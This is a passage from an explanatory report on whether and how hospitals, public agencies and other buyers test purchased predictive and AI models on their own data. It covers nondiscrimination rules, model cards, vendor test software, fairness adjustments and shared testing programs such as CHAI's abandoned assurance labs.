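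In January 2025, the HHS Office for Civil Rights, which enforces the rule, issued a letter explaining what might count as reasonable efforts. *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025) lists eight ways to reduce the risk. Two of them, monitoring a tool's potential impacts and auditing it in "real world" scenarios, could involve local evaluation. The others include writing policies, training staff, keeping an internal list of tools and telling patients about them.

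The office also suggests that hospitals check whether a tool's output varies with a patient's recorded race, sex or age. The check shows whether the tool uses the trait, but not whether it is less accurate for one group. Suppose a sepsis model ignores race but catches 60% of cases among white patients and 40% among Black patients. Changing the race in the records would not change the scores, so the check would miss the problem. The hospital could find it only by comparing scores with outcomes.

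A hospital can sometimes correct a biased tool without testing it on its own patients. An older equation for kidney function gave different results for Black patients, who then got fewer referrals to specialists. Researchers had already published the problem and a replacement equation existed, so a hospital could switch without first measuring the harm locally, which would have delayed the fix.

When the office judges whether a hospital's efforts were reasonable, it may consider the hospital's size and resources, what it knew about a possible problem and whether it has a process for evaluating its tools. Having such a process therefore helps the hospital's case, but a bad result can hurt it by showing that the hospital knew about a possible problem.

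### Is anyone enforcing it?

HHS can take away federal funding from a hospital that breaks the rule and refuses to fix the problem. Few hospitals could survive without Medicare, so the penalty is severe but hard to impose. There seem to be no public cases of HHS penalizing a hospital over a decision tool. Shortly before the May 2025 deadline, the American College of Radiology said that the department's reorganization and the removal of online compliance resources had made HHS's enforcement intentions less clear.

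The rule is still in force. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the parts of the wider regulation that concerned gender identity. The other provisions stand, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026), and the section on decision tools is not listed among those struck down.

In a related change that may matter more, HHS ended liability for disparate impact under its Title VI rules on July 23, 2026. Title VI bars race discrimination in federally funded programs, and Section 1557 builds on it. HHS will still consider statistical disparities as possible evidence of *intentional* discrimination. HHS did not seek public comment before making the change, which took effect immediately, according to LeadingAge, an association of nonprofit providers of services for older people.

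Hospitals still have to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination, but it is now unclear what HHS would do about a model that unintentionally misses more cases among Black patients. The change could make testing safer for hospitals, since they have less to fear from holding a bad result, but it could also give them less reason to test, since the disparity itself is less of a threat. The second effect is probably larger, because few hospitals would pay for a test just because the result had become less dangerous.

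A researcher could measure the rule's effect on testing by comparing models within the same hospital. If testing increased after May 2025 for models that use race or sex, but not for models that use none of the traits listed in the rule, the rule would be a likely reason.

### Colorado and the European Union

Colorado and the European Union have passed broader laws on high-risk AI, including tools for hiring and lending. Neither law requires deployers to measure a model's accuracy on their own data.

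Colorado's 2024 law would have come closest to requiring deployers to test their systems. It would have required them to review each high-risk system every year for discrimination and to write an impact assessment that included any metrics they used to evaluate its performance. A deployer that discovered discrimination would have had to tell the state's attorney general within 90 days. Such a reporting duty is a sensible way to uncover harm, but it also gives deployers a reason to avoid finding it. The state postponed the law to June 2026 and then, in May 2026, replaced it with a narrower one due to take effect in January 2027. The new law mostly concerns telling people about automated decisions and giving them a way to challenge the results.

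The EU AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the provider's instructions, assign people to oversee the system and monitor how it works. They must also ensure that input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative. Public bodies and lenders, among others, must assess the effects on people's fundamental rights. Because the monitoring is based on the provider's instructions, whether an employer has to run a local test may depend on whether those instructions call for one. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring.

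### Indemnities and safe harbors

An *indemnity clause* is a promise in a contract that one side will cover the other's losses. If a vendor promises to pay for discrimination claims, the deployer has less reason to test. Vendors can also demand indemnities from deployers, which gives deployers more reason to test. Many software contracts cap what the vendor will pay, for example at one year's fees. A deployer that overlooks the cap may skip the test because it thinks the vendor bears the risk, when the deployer still bears most of it.

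Courts don't always enforce these promises. In *Equal Rights Center v. Niles Bolton Associates* (2010), a federal appeals court refused to let an apartment developer recover from its architect the cost of violating disability and housing law. The court reasoned that a developer would have less incentive to comply if it could pass on the whole cost. The case concerned buildings, but the same reasoning could apply to an employer that bought a biased hiring tool.

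A vendor could give customers a reason to test by offering an indemnity that pays only if the customer has tested the tool on its own data and reported any problems. There seem to be no published figures on how many AI contracts include indemnities, with or without such a condition.

A *safe harbor* protects an organization from liability if it meets certain conditions, and those conditions determine which behavior it rewards. Colorado's 2024 law offered a defense to deployers that found and fixed a violation through testing or internal review and also followed a recognized framework for managing AI risk. This defense would have rewarded deployers for looking for violations, which a safe harbor that required only a written policy would not do.

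Since the 1990s, US lending law has generally barred applicants and regulators from using the results of a lender's voluntary discrimination tests against it, provided the lender corrects what it finds. But this protection covers only tests that create new information, such as sending people to pose as borrowers. Analyzing existing loan records doesn't qualify, so a bank that checks a purchased credit model against its past loans, the most ordinary kind of local evaluation, is not protected.

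### Does more liability lead to more testing?

No study seems to have measured whether organizations that deploy AI tested it more, or better, after a change in liability. The nearest evidence comes from medical malpractice and concerns how doctors treat patients.

*Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) compares patients in the US military's health system who could and could not sue over negligent care. Active-duty patients at military hospitals could not sue, but their family members at the same hospitals could, and so could anyone treated at a civilian hospital. Base hospital closures also forced some patients to change where they got care. Frakes and Gruber found suggestive evidence from these comparisons that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on inpatient care by 5%, with no measurable harm to patients.

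This suggests that the threat of a lawsuit changes what medical professionals do, but the extra care may protect the doctor more than the patient. Hospitals could respond similarly to liability for AI, by running tests that would look good in court but are unlikely to find problems. They may also respond less than the doctors did, because an insurer or the government usually pays for an extra scan, while a hospital must itself pay to test its sepsis model.

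## What vendors supply: model cards, fact sheets and test tools

Vendors can make a local test cheaper, since they know how their models work and often store the predictions that a test needs. They can give a buyer:

- a *description* of the model, including its purpose and the data behind it;
- *test results from other organizations*, such as the AUROC that Epic reported for its sepsis model;
- *software* that runs a test on the buyer's own data.

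A *model card* is a vendor's structured description of a model's data, intended use and results from tests done elsewhere. Of the materials vendors supply, only the test tools can produce a local evaluation, and somebody has to run them.

A card can still affect whether a buyer tests. If a small rural hospital reads that a vendor built its model at two large city hospitals, it should raise its estimate of *p*, the chance that a test would change its decision. A card full of high accuracy figures could just as easily reassure the hospital and lower that estimate. Test software reduces *C*, the cost of the test.

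### The federal model card rule

Since January 2025, US hospitals have been able to look up a model card for many of the predictive tools in their record software. In its HTI-1 rule, finalized in December 2023, the federal health technology office required vendors of the software it certifies to provide these cards. Certified software supports care at more than 96% of hospitals, according to MLO's *HHS finalizes rule to advance health IT interoperability and algorithm transparency*.

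Vendors had to give users 31 pieces of information about each predictive tool they supplied, such as a sepsis alert. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post, summarizes them:

- who built the tool and who paid for it;
- its intended use and patients, and its known risks and limits;
- the data it learned from;
- how the vendor validated it and how well it performs;
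- how the vendor would maintain and monitor it.

Two of the card's 31 items covered the tool's validity and fairness in local data, but a vendor could mark both as unavailable, so the card did not require anyone to run a local test.

### The case for dropping the cards

ASTP/ONC proposed to abolish the model cards less than a year after they appeared. In its proposed rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (HTI-5), published on December 29, 2025, the office said there was no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed any of the information. It also knew of no public evidence that the cards had led anyone to remove a poor algorithm or test one on local data.

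Vendors had told the office that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the cards while treating patients. The vendors also thought it unfair that the rule covered certified record software but not similar tools sold by many other technology companies. The office added that the requirements slowed innovation and conflicted with President Trump's order to remove barriers to AI.

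When ASTP/ONC issued HTI-1, it estimated that model cards would lead hospitals to choose better sepsis models, saving up to $3 billion over ten years. It later wrote that the expected benefits were not appearing.

The evidence that clinicians ignored the cards is thin. It came from a trade association of record vendors, whose members had to pay for the cards. Vendors could presumably have counted how often users opened a card, but the office cited no such count. The office also helps fund the American Hospital Association's yearly survey, so it had a way to ask hospitals whether they used the cards. The lack of public evidence that clinicians read the cards could mean that they didn't, or that nobody measured whether they did.

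The office was probably right that the cards caused little local testing, since a card doesn't lower the cost of a test or make anyone responsible for running it. But the office also concluded that the information was not valuable to organizations deciding whether to use a tool. That doesn't follow from what busy clinicians do, because a nurse on a night shift can't choose another sepsis model. According to Nonalgorithmic, most people who commented on the card proposal opposed it, and some said that the real readers were hospitals' governance, purchasing and safety teams.

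### The final rule

The office, now called ONC, released the final version of HTI-5 on October 26, 2026. It was much less sweeping than the proposal, as Landi (2026) reports in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*. The office removed 14 of its 60 certification criteria, after proposing to remove 34. But it still ended the requirements to supply the cards and to manage the risks of predictive tools. Vendors must supply the cards until the change takes effect on December 28.

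ONC acknowledged that transparency has value but argued that the safety of algorithms should be handled by the FDA and under the federal nondiscrimination rule. Neither fully replaces the cards. The FDA does not review many of the tools in record software. Under the nondiscrimination rule, hospitals that relied on the cards to find tools that use race or sex will now have to ask the vendor.

Electronic health record vendors were happier. Their trade group, the EHR Association (2026), was pleased that ONC had adopted several of its recommendations, though its statement did not mention the model cards.

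Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 items into their purchase contracts and ask for them again whenever the vendor updates the model. This should work for a large health system that a vendor wants to keep. A small hospital has less bargaining power, and vendors refused similar requests from some of the cities whose employees described how they buy AI. Vendors that have already written cards could keep publishing them at little extra cost, but it is too early to know whether they will.

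The same post describes a Medicare pilot that shows what a card can't reveal. In Texas, an AI system approved 62% of the treatment requests it reviewed. People then reviewed the rest and reversed more than half of the decisions not to approve, which raised the approval rate to 84%. The vendors earn part of their pay from savings on denials. A card could have disclosed how Medicare paid the vendors, but only a comparison of the AI's decisions with the reviewers' could show how often they disagreed.

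### What vendors write when the form is voluntary

Outside health care, many US public agencies ask for a similar document, though no law requires it. The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 public organizations, publishes an AI FactSheet with 23 open-ended questions for vendors. A vendor that wants to join the coalition or sell to its members usually has to complete one.

Kuehnert and colleagues analyzed all 39 FactSheets that vendors had submitted by October 2025. Two researchers scored each answer from 1 to 3 for how much it disclosed. The team also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies.

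Vendors were best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 got the top score for this. They were much less forthcoming about data and accuracy:

- 22 disclosed little or nothing useful about the training data. One wrote only that it had used "tens of thousands of images".
- 21 gave no performance results, although 18 of these mentioned some measure of performance.
- None reported a test on a publicly available dataset, which would have let buyers compare products.

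Even the answers with numbers were hard to use. One vendor reported 90% accuracy in internal testing, but a city can't judge that figure without knowing what the vendor asked the system. Another answered the question about performance by saying its tool cut the time it takes to write a report by 70% to 90%. That may well matter to a buyer, but it doesn't measure the quality of the reports.

Some vendors withheld information because the coalition publishes FactSheets in a searchable registry, and they worried that competitors would copy their methods. Others couldn't answer because they had built their products on another company's model, such as GPT-4, and did not know what data that company had used. A confidential form might get better answers from the first group but not from the second.

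Officials wanted different things from the forms. Some wanted evidence that a system was good enough for their agency, but the answers rarely provided it. A finance specialist wanted an explanation of how the product would solve the problem, not technical details. Others treated the form as the start of a conversation. A privacy specialist recalled a vendor that gave imperfect but honest answers because it trusted the city not to use those answers against it.

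Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that the FactSheet works better as a conversation starter than as an evaluation. The coalition's own reviewers mainly check that the forms are complete. The researchers advise the coalition not to certify products based on the forms alone, and recommend combining the forms with independent audits, pilots or system tests.

The vendors in the sample are probably more open than most, because they volunteered for a coalition on responsible AI. The study did not measure whether a FactSheet ever led an agency to run a test, and the government's evidence on model cards has the same gap. A blank answer could be useful if it led an official to ask for trial access, but nobody has counted how often that happens.

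More specific questions might help. New York City's law specifies which ratios auditors must calculate, and the published audits do contain numbers, though these often describe other employers' applicants. A form that asked for the AUROC, the number of cases and where they came from would at least make a missing answer obvious.

### Software that runs the test

In 2024 Epic released *seismometer*, a free, open-source Python package for testing predictive models from any vendor. Epic also offers customers a related validation suite meant to gather and match the necessary data automatically.

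To test a deterioration score with seismometer, a hospital needs two tables:

- *predictions*, with a row for each score that includes the patient, the time and traits such as age and sex;
- *events*, with a row for each thing that happened to a patient, such as a transfer to intensive care, and its time.

Staff also write a short configuration file that specifies which event counts as the outcome, how long after a score the event may occur, and which groups to compare. The software then matches scores to events and draws charts, including the ROC curve, a calibration chart, and the sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value at each threshold. Other charts compare groups of patients, show how much warning the score gave, and relate outcomes to whether staff intervened.

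As with a bank's back-test, none of this requires the model's code or training data.

The software calculates the results, but they depend on choices staff make first. In this invented example, four patients on one ward each trigger one alert on the same day.

| Patient | Time of alert | Moved to intensive care | If any alert during the stay counts | If the move must follow within 24 hours | If the move must follow within 8 hours |
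|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 p.m. | 6 p.m. | Right | Right | Right |
| B | 9 a.m. | 11 p.m. | Right | Right | Wrong |
| C | 4 p.m. | 3:30 p.m. | Right | Left out | Left out |
| D | Noon | Never | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Share of alerts that are right | | | 3 of 4 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

Patient C was already in intensive care when the alert fired, so the alert was useless, but under the most generous rule it still counts as a success. The software would calculate all three results correctly. At Michigan, similar choices changed the AUROC of Epic's sepsis model from 0.87 to 0.47.

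Staff also have to set the threshold, decide what result would stop the launch, and choose whether to count patients or alerts. These are partly medical decisions, so a hospital with nobody who can make them will get charts but not a usable evaluation.

### How much work does the software save?

The Stanford team that audited two end-of-life models expected to save about 40 of its 115 staff hours per setting by reusing its code. If free software saved another hospital as much time, it would cut the work by roughly a third.

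That would cut the cost of the hypothetical hospital's test from $50,000 to about $33,000, still well above the expected gain of $20,000. Epic's suite could save more if it does gather the data automatically, because collecting and matching records is a large part of the work. It would save the most on models whose scores Epic's software already stores, including the bundled models that hospitals seem especially likely to leave untested.

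There seem to be no public figures on how many hospitals have run seismometer or the suite, or how many models they have tested. Download counts would not show this, because automated systems also download packages, and a hospital may download one and never use it.

National survey data can't show whether the new software increased testing either. More of Epic's customers reported testing most of their models in 2024 than in 2023, but the 2024 survey closed that September, so hospitals had at most a few months to install the software, test most of their models with it and report the results.

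If cost was holding independent hospitals back, they should have gained the most from a free tool, yet they reported slightly less testing in 2024 than in 2023. That is weak evidence against the tool, because it was new and many independent hospitals lack the staff to prepare the two tables. *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information* (Olsen, 2026) reports that the health care sector was still asking for help in evaluating AI tools in June 2026, two years after Epic's release, which suggests that free software hasn't solved the problem.

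Epic could answer much of this by publishing how many customers have tested each of its models with the suite. The number of those customers who then changed a threshold or switched a model off would be even more useful.

### Should the seller write the test?

A company that sells models benefits from test software that makes them look good. It can get this result without falsifying anything, by choosing which chart appears first or whether the default settings count patients or alerts. At the Tufts hospitals, Epic's newer sepsis model looked far better when researchers used each patient's highest score than when they checked it hour by hour. A vendor could make the first method the default and defend it as common practice.

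The usual reply is that anyone can inspect open code. A researcher can check how the software calculates each figure, correct mistakes and add missing charts. A hospital can also run the same software on a competitor's model. Open code addresses the worry that the software miscalculates well, and is much better than a vendor's unexplained accuracy figure.

Open code does less to address the worry about omissions. Someone who doesn't know that a chart should exist won't notice that it is missing by reading the code, and the hospitals that most need ready-made software are the least able to review it. Open code for the charts also doesn't show whether the vendor's other software exported all the scores. A hospital can partly check this by comparing the number of patients in the predictions table with its own admissions.

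The vendors' conflict of interest is a reason to have outsiders choose the test software's default settings, but not a good reason to avoid the software. A hospital learns more from testing a model on its own patients, even if the test slightly favors the model, than from reading a completely accurate model card based on other patients.

### What a buyer can fix without access to the model

Most vendors don't let buyers change the model, which limits what buyers can do about a bad test result. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) examines how much a buyer can repair by adjusting only the model's outputs.

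The study examined an *early warning system*, software that predicts which students will not finish their program so that advisors can offer help. A public college in Ontario had bought a platform that built such models automatically. The college's staff could see little of how the platform prepared the data and could not change the algorithms it chose.

The researchers could not experiment on the college's system, so they built a substitute of the same general type from 168,550 of the college's student records. They treated the substitute as if a vendor controlled it, trying six published methods for reducing unfairness without opening or retraining the model. They measured the results on 42,138 students whose records they had set aside.

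The substitute ranked students fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.86. But it predicted success for 92% of international students and 76% of domestic students. Although the higher rate was an advantage for international students who were doing well, no advisor would contact those who were struggling but predicted to succeed.

| | Domestic students predicted to succeed | International students predicted to succeed | Struggling domestic students missed | Struggling international students missed |
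|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 76% | 92% | 44% | 56% |
| Change borderline predictions to favor the smaller group | 71% | 92% | 38% | 58% |
| Change predictions that a second model identifies as biased | 76% | 96% | 44% | 77% |
| Give each group its own cutoff, aiming for 50% predicted to succeed | 47% | 44% | 16% | 9% |

The methods in the second and third rows widened the gap in predicted success. Both require one group to be labeled as disadvantaged, and the researchers' versions gave that label to the smaller group. International students were the smaller group, so the model predicted success for even more of them and missed more of those who were struggling.

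The separate cutoffs in the last row nearly closed the gap and missed far fewer struggling students, but only by flagging more than half of all students. The researchers estimated that the college's advisors could handle roughly 8% to 25%.

Another method produced the best example of what the researchers call *fairness theatre*, in which the numbers on a dashboard improve but the errors that affect people do not. Among students who went on to succeed, the gap between the shares of women and men whose success the model correctly predicted shrank from 3.5 percentage points to 0.3. The gap shrank largely because the model now predicted success for nearly everyone. As a result, the share of struggling women it missed rose from 56% to 84%, and the share of struggling men rose from 41% to 73%.

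The other two methods changed little. The researchers abandoned a seventh because it would have needed months of computing time. No method could do much for students whose gender the college had not recorded as male or female, because only 42 of them were in the test data.

These figures describe a substitute model at one college, and McConvey and colleagues don't claim that the real system makes the same errors. They didn't try to repair the model with full access, so the study can't show how much access would have helped. Some of the difficulty would remain even with full access, because when groups succeed at different rates, no realistic model can satisfy every common definition of fairness at once.

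The researchers' results suggest that colleges can detect a misdirected correction, although the researchers argue that vendors withhold the information needed to do so. They found the problem by comparing predictions with outcomes for each group, which a college could do with its own records. When they identified the disadvantaged group by the measured gap instead of by group size, the borderline method narrowed the gap. Lack of access limits a buyer's ability to fix a model much more than its ability to measure the problem.

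| What a local test finds | Can the buyer fix it? |
|---|---|
| Too many false alarms or missed cases at the current threshold | Partly, if the software lets it move the threshold, but fewer of one means more of the other |
| Predicted risks too high or too low overall | Yes, by recalibrating the scores |
| Data arriving in the wrong format | Usually, because the buyer controls its own records |
| More errors in one group | Sometimes, with separate cutoffs, but this may only move the errors and can be illegal |
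| Poor ranking of who is at risk | No, the vendor has to retrain the model or add information |
| A model that predicts the wrong thing | No, the vendor has to build it again |

US law forbids employers to use different cutoffs by race or sex on employment tests. The last row also applies to the college, which counted students who had transferred or left for lack of money as failures. No adjustment to the scores could separate these students from those who needed academic help.

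Vendors can let buyers fix more of the problems found in testing. Epic's second sepsis model lets each hospital retrain it on its own patients, so a hospital can try to improve poor ranking. Where the vendor doesn't offer this, the buyer can still complain, negotiate or stop using the model. Before paying for a test, a buyer should therefore secure the right to switch the model off.

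## Shared help for organizations that cannot test alone

Even with free testing software, a small hospital needs people to extract the records, define the outcome and interpret the charts. It could share some of this work with other hospitals. A central laboratory could test a model once for all of them, hospitals could run their own tests with common software and methods, or outside experts could help each hospital test on its own patients.

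| | What it saves the hospital | What the hospital still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Central laboratory | Collecting data and analyzing results for a general test | A check on its own patients, with its own threshold and data feed |
| Common software and methods | Designing the test and writing the code | Staff who can prepare the data and interpret the results |
| Outside experts | Hiring specialists for a few tests a year | Access to the data, clinicians' time and a manager who will act on the result |

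A laboratory is the cheapest option per hospital. If a test costs $200,000 and 100 hospitals use the result, each hospital's share is $2,000. The laboratory can also compare competing products on the same patients, which helps hospitals decide what to buy.

But the results describe the laboratory's patients. A hospital could adjust the results for how common the condition is among its own patients, but the model's accuracy may also differ there, as it did among the nine hospitals in the University of Michigan study. A laboratory with data from many sites could publish the range of results as well as the average. If the range were wide, a hospital would know that it needs its own test, but not where in the range its results would fall.

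### The laboratories that CHAI dropped

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) is a nonprofit whose members include health systems, technology companies and startups. In December 2023 its leaders proposed a national network of "assurance labs". They hoped a shared resource would make up for differences in how well organizations could test AI, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Assurance labs urgently needed as healthcare AI expands*. CHAI later talked of about 30 labs spread across the country's regions and populations, and the Biden administration supported the idea.

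Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs* (February 2026) gives the fullest account of what happened next. In October 2024 about 80 people from member organizations met to discuss the plan. They were still asking who the customers would be, who would pay and how poorer organizations would get the results. Meanwhile, CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, was telling reporters that two laboratories would be running by the end of the year. CHAI gave up on the network in early 2025 but announced no change until June.

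Anderson now calls the idea a misstep. He says CHAI assumed that doctors and nurses would most want tests before a purchase, but they cared more about monitoring after launch. One of the country's best-resourced hospitals told him it was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models. That expense is a good argument for sharing costs, but the hospital would still have had to monitor its models after a laboratory tested them once.

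Politics can't be the main reason the network failed, because CHAI had dropped the plan months before the Trump administration publicly attacked the organization in October 2025. Two senior health officials wrote then that they would not make taxpayers fund assurance labs, so a federally funded revival is unlikely for now.

Some smaller services also test models. The medical schools of Mount Sinai and Morehouse gave the company BeeKeeperAI de-identified patient data, and it runs vendors' heart failure models on that data in a secure environment. Gizmodo's *Inside the AI Healthcare Coalition That the Trump Admin Hates* reports that CHAI has certified BeeKeeperAI and Citadel AI, which offer a voluntary test that hospitals can ask vendors to take. These companies are probably the two "assurance labs" that Becker's Hospital Review's *Trump administration seeks to sideline healthcare AI coalition*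 mentions.

CHAI's *Assurance Resource Providers* says that the model's developer approves the parameters for the performance report and that publishing the results is optional. Buyers may therefore see mostly good results. In February 2026, CHAI told its partners to stop calling themselves certified while it reorganized the program, according to one of the companies.

The American Heart Association is building a laboratory with the company Dandelion Health to test models that predict cardiovascular and related diseases. The laboratory's narrower scope should help, because it can test many products on data from the same set of heart patients. The National Institutes of Health also tried out an assurance lab on its own research projects. Without standard methods, investigators often relied on custom tools and spent a lot of time on costly or duplicated work (NIH (2026)). Shared methods might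 therefore save effort even without a permanent laboratory.

### Guidance and a certificate instead

CHAI then turned to advising hospitals on how to manage AI themselves. In June 2025 it announced a partnership with the Joint Commission, which sets standards for hospitals and accredits them (Joint Commission (2025)). That September the two organizations issued *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, guidance for health systems.

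The guidance recommends testing on local data and regular bias audits, according to *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), a commentary in the medical journal JAMA. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI and Joint Commission release guiding document for health systems using AI* reports that hospitals should also ask vendors whether local validation is possible, name the people responsible for monitoring, and match the amount of monitoring to the risk and the setting.

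In June 2026 the Joint Commission began a voluntary program to certify healthcare organizations that use AI responsibly. The program covers monitoring and validation, among other areas, but does not certify products (Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*). Joint Commission leaders told Olsen (2026) that they had designed it for small rural clinics as well as large health systems (*Can certification help solve healthcare’s AI governance gap?*).

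The first health system to earn the certificate was Hackensack Meridian Health, the largest in New Jersey. It says it evaluates and monitors its tools for safety, performance and possible bias (Hackensack Meridian Health's *HMH becomes first health system to earn Responsible Use of AI* (2026)). But its medical informatics chief said it had been refining its oversight of AI for years (Hughes's *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission’s responsible health AI certification* (2026)), so the certificate may have recognized testing it would have done anyway.

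Whether the certificate leads to more testing will depend on what reviewers ask to see. A hospital can write a monitoring policy in an afternoon, but that wouldn't be enough if reviewers picked one model and asked for its latest local results and what the hospital did about them. The Joint Commission could also require such results for its ordinary accreditation, which would be close to a mandate because many hospitals use that accreditation to qualify for Medicare.

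The American College of Radiology launched a similar program for radiology departments on December 2, 2026. The accreditation covers how departments govern, deploy and monitor AI, starting with ten pilot sites in 2027 (Jeffries (2026), in *ACR launches world’s 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities*).

### Expert help for five sites

The Health AI Partnership, which Duke University's Institute for Health Innovation coordinates, uses a *hub-and-spoke* model to bring expertise to organizations that lack it. A coordinating center matches the hubs, such as academic hospitals, law firms and vendors, with the spokes, which are the clinics and hospitals they help. *Eliminating the AI digital divide by building local capacity* (Gulamali, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes the design and a pilot with five spokes. Four are federally qualified health centers, which receive federal money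 to treat people whether or not they can pay, and the fifth is a community hospital.

The program was due to run for 12 months from August 2024. Philanthropy funded it, so the sites paid nothing for the help. *Bridging the AI Digital Divide in the Safety Net* (Balu and Hasan, 2025) lists the tools the sites chose. The last column of this table lists what each site could compare its tool with.

| Site | Tool | What a local test could use |
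|---|---|---|
| Minneapolis | Epic's model for missed appointments | Records of who turned up |
| Raleigh, North Carolina | Epic's second sepsis model | Later diagnoses of sepsis |
| San Diego | Screening for diabetic eye disease | Specialists' readings of the same images |
| Flagstaff, Arizona | Software that drafts visit notes | Clinicians' ratings of the drafts |
| Cleveland, Texas | Software that drafts visit notes | Clinicians' ratings of the drafts |

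Each site got a mentor and a project plan built around eight decisions, from choosing a problem to updating or retiring the tool. The fifth is to evaluate the tool's safety, effectiveness and fairness in its intended setting before clinical use, and the seventh is to monitor it. Sites could also attend office hours on regulation, contracts, product testing and seismometer, Epic's free test software.

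Balu and Hasan's training example shows why expertise helps. Duke had built a model to predict sepsis in children, and it had an AUROC of 0.82 on old records and 0.86 on more recent ones. The team then ran it silently for two months on 1,475 patient encounters. They expected about two alarms a day and got 30. The model was flagging almost every child in the emergency department within an hour of arrival.

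The cause was *label leakage*, in which information about the outcome gets into the data a model learns from. The team retrained the model without layer normalization, which rescales values inside the network. On the old records, the AUROC fell only to 0.78, but the area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects how often alerts are right, fell from 0.48 to 0.01. Any hospital would have noticed 30 alarms a day, but few small hospitals could have traced them to label leakage.

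It is unclear how many of the five sites tested their tools. In October 2025, Gulamali and colleagues wrote that an independent evaluation was under way but that there were no findings to share yet, and there still don't seem to be any. The participants whom Balu and Hasan quote praise the help with governance and the contact with other organizations. One says the team is more confident, but none mentions a test result.

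The best account of a single site is Fierce Healthcare's *‘I wish we could be more optimistic’*, about North Country HealthCare, the Arizona participant. It runs 13 small clinics, and some of its clinicians were already using free AI tools on their own. Jennifer Cortes, a doctor there, wanted an approved tool with some safeguards. The clinics had internet trouble almost daily, and their record software was about to lose support. The chief information officer and the compliance director had left since the program began. When Cortes's team started on rules for AI, they found they first had to improve their data management in general.

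North Country was preparing to survey patients and clinicians before a trial of its note-writing tool. To measure accuracy, someone would still have to compare the notes with what happened in the visits. Outside experts could design that comparison, but they couldn't fix the internet connection, and their free advice didn't cover the tool's price, which had made the leadership reluctant to join.

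Gulamali and colleagues recommend that each spoke have its own team, with a project manager, IT staff, analysts, a clinician and a senior executive, though outsiders can fill some of the roles. Center for Care Innovations' *Navigating the AI Landscape for the Health Care Safety Net* reports more modest advice from a session for safety-net organizations, which is that most can train existing IT, compliance and legal staff. That may be enough to choose a tool and ask a vendor good questions, but a test also needs someone who can work with the data.

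The pilot is tiny compared with the need. The United States has about 1,500 community health centers and 6,200 hospitals. Stanford's team expected a repeat audit to take 75 staff hours. At that rate, testing one model at all 7,700 organizations would take 577,500 hours, or about 320 people working for a year, and would cost about $58 million at $100 an hour. The true cost would be higher, because few clinics have data as well organized as Stanford's and most organizations use more than one model. Even so, a national program looks affordable if enough sites have usable data.

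Organizations that run record software for many clinics could lower the cost of testing by preparing the data once and then testing the model separately for each clinic. OCHIN, a nonprofit that works with community clinics, is one candidate. OCHIN (2026) describes helping an Ohio health center with about 30,000 patients adopt AI and measure the results, though the main goal was to reduce the time clinicians spend on documentation.

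### What the record-software program proves

The partnership's main precedent is a federal program that helped doctors and hospitals switch from paper to electronic records. The HITECH Act of 2009 offered payments to those that switched, but small and rural hospitals still lagged. In 2010 the government set up Regional Extension Centers to help providers choose software, install it and keep it secure. By 2014, 89% of the centers' participants had adopted all or part of an electronic record system, compared with 58% of non-participants. Gulamali and colleagues cite these figures, from a 2016 evaluation, as evidence that the help worked.

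The gap of 31 percentage points doesn't reliably measure how much the centers contributed, because providers chose whether to take part. A practice that had already decided to buy record software had a reason to sign up for help. Suppose that 99% of keen practices and 49% of reluctant ones adopt the software, with or without help. If 80% of participants and 18% of non-participants are keen, the adoption rates would be exactly 89% and 58%, even though the help had no effect.

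The two groups would have to differ a lot for this to explain the whole gap, so the centers probably helped. The comparison could also understate their effect, because they targeted rural and underserved providers, who tend to adopt more slowly. To separate these effects, a researcher would need to compare practices that differed only in whether a center had room for them.

Even if the centers caused the whole difference, adopting software is easier to encourage than testing it. A practice that adopted electronic records could get a federal payment, and a vendor that helped could gain a sale. Nobody pays a clinic to test a model, and the vendor may lose a customer if the result is bad. Installing a record system is also one large project, while a clinic has to test each model and keep monitoring it. Help with adoption could even lower the share of models that clinics have tested, if clinics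 add models faster than they test them.

The switch to electronic records did not go smoothly for everyone either. In CHCF (2025), leaders of the California Health Care Foundation, which is working with the partnership on a program for California, recall a fragmented process that was expensive to fix. The switch also went differently at well-resourced providers than at those that serve poor patients.

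### What Minnesota's health systems asked for

Minnesota has set up an AI resource center, the MN-AIR Hub, at the state university. In September 2025 the hub's researchers met with ten leaders from six health systems. The findings appear in a collection of abstracts, Melton, Trofholz and colleagues (2026), *2025 Advances in Learning Health System Sciences (AiLHSS) Conference*.

The leaders mostly used AI for documentation and operations, and rarely for clinical decisions. They often couldn't get enough information from vendors to judge a particular tool, and they worried about how to standardize evaluation and monitor whether tools worked. They wanted practical guidelines, staff training, dashboards showing each model's performance and financial return, and ways to get vendors to disclose more. They also said they already used CHAI's model cards and found them valuable. This is slight evidence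 against the federal claim that nobody reads such cards, although the federal cards were different documents.

A performance dashboard would give these leaders local results if somebody supplied it with outcomes from their own patients. The published list of requests does not include a central laboratory, which fits Anderson's account of what CHAI's members wanted. However, ten people at a conference on using data to improve care are hardly typical. The hub has so far promised a website of resources and further research, and has not mentioned running tests for anyone.

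### Sharing among banks and employers

Banks and employers don't seem to have a similar program of free expert help. Small banks could hire outside validators under the 2011 guidance, but each bank had to pay for its own. In finance, the closest thing to a shared resource is probably the set of labeled scam messages that the Nigerian researchers published. Employers can share the cost of New York City's pooled audits, but these audits let an employer comply without looking at its own results.

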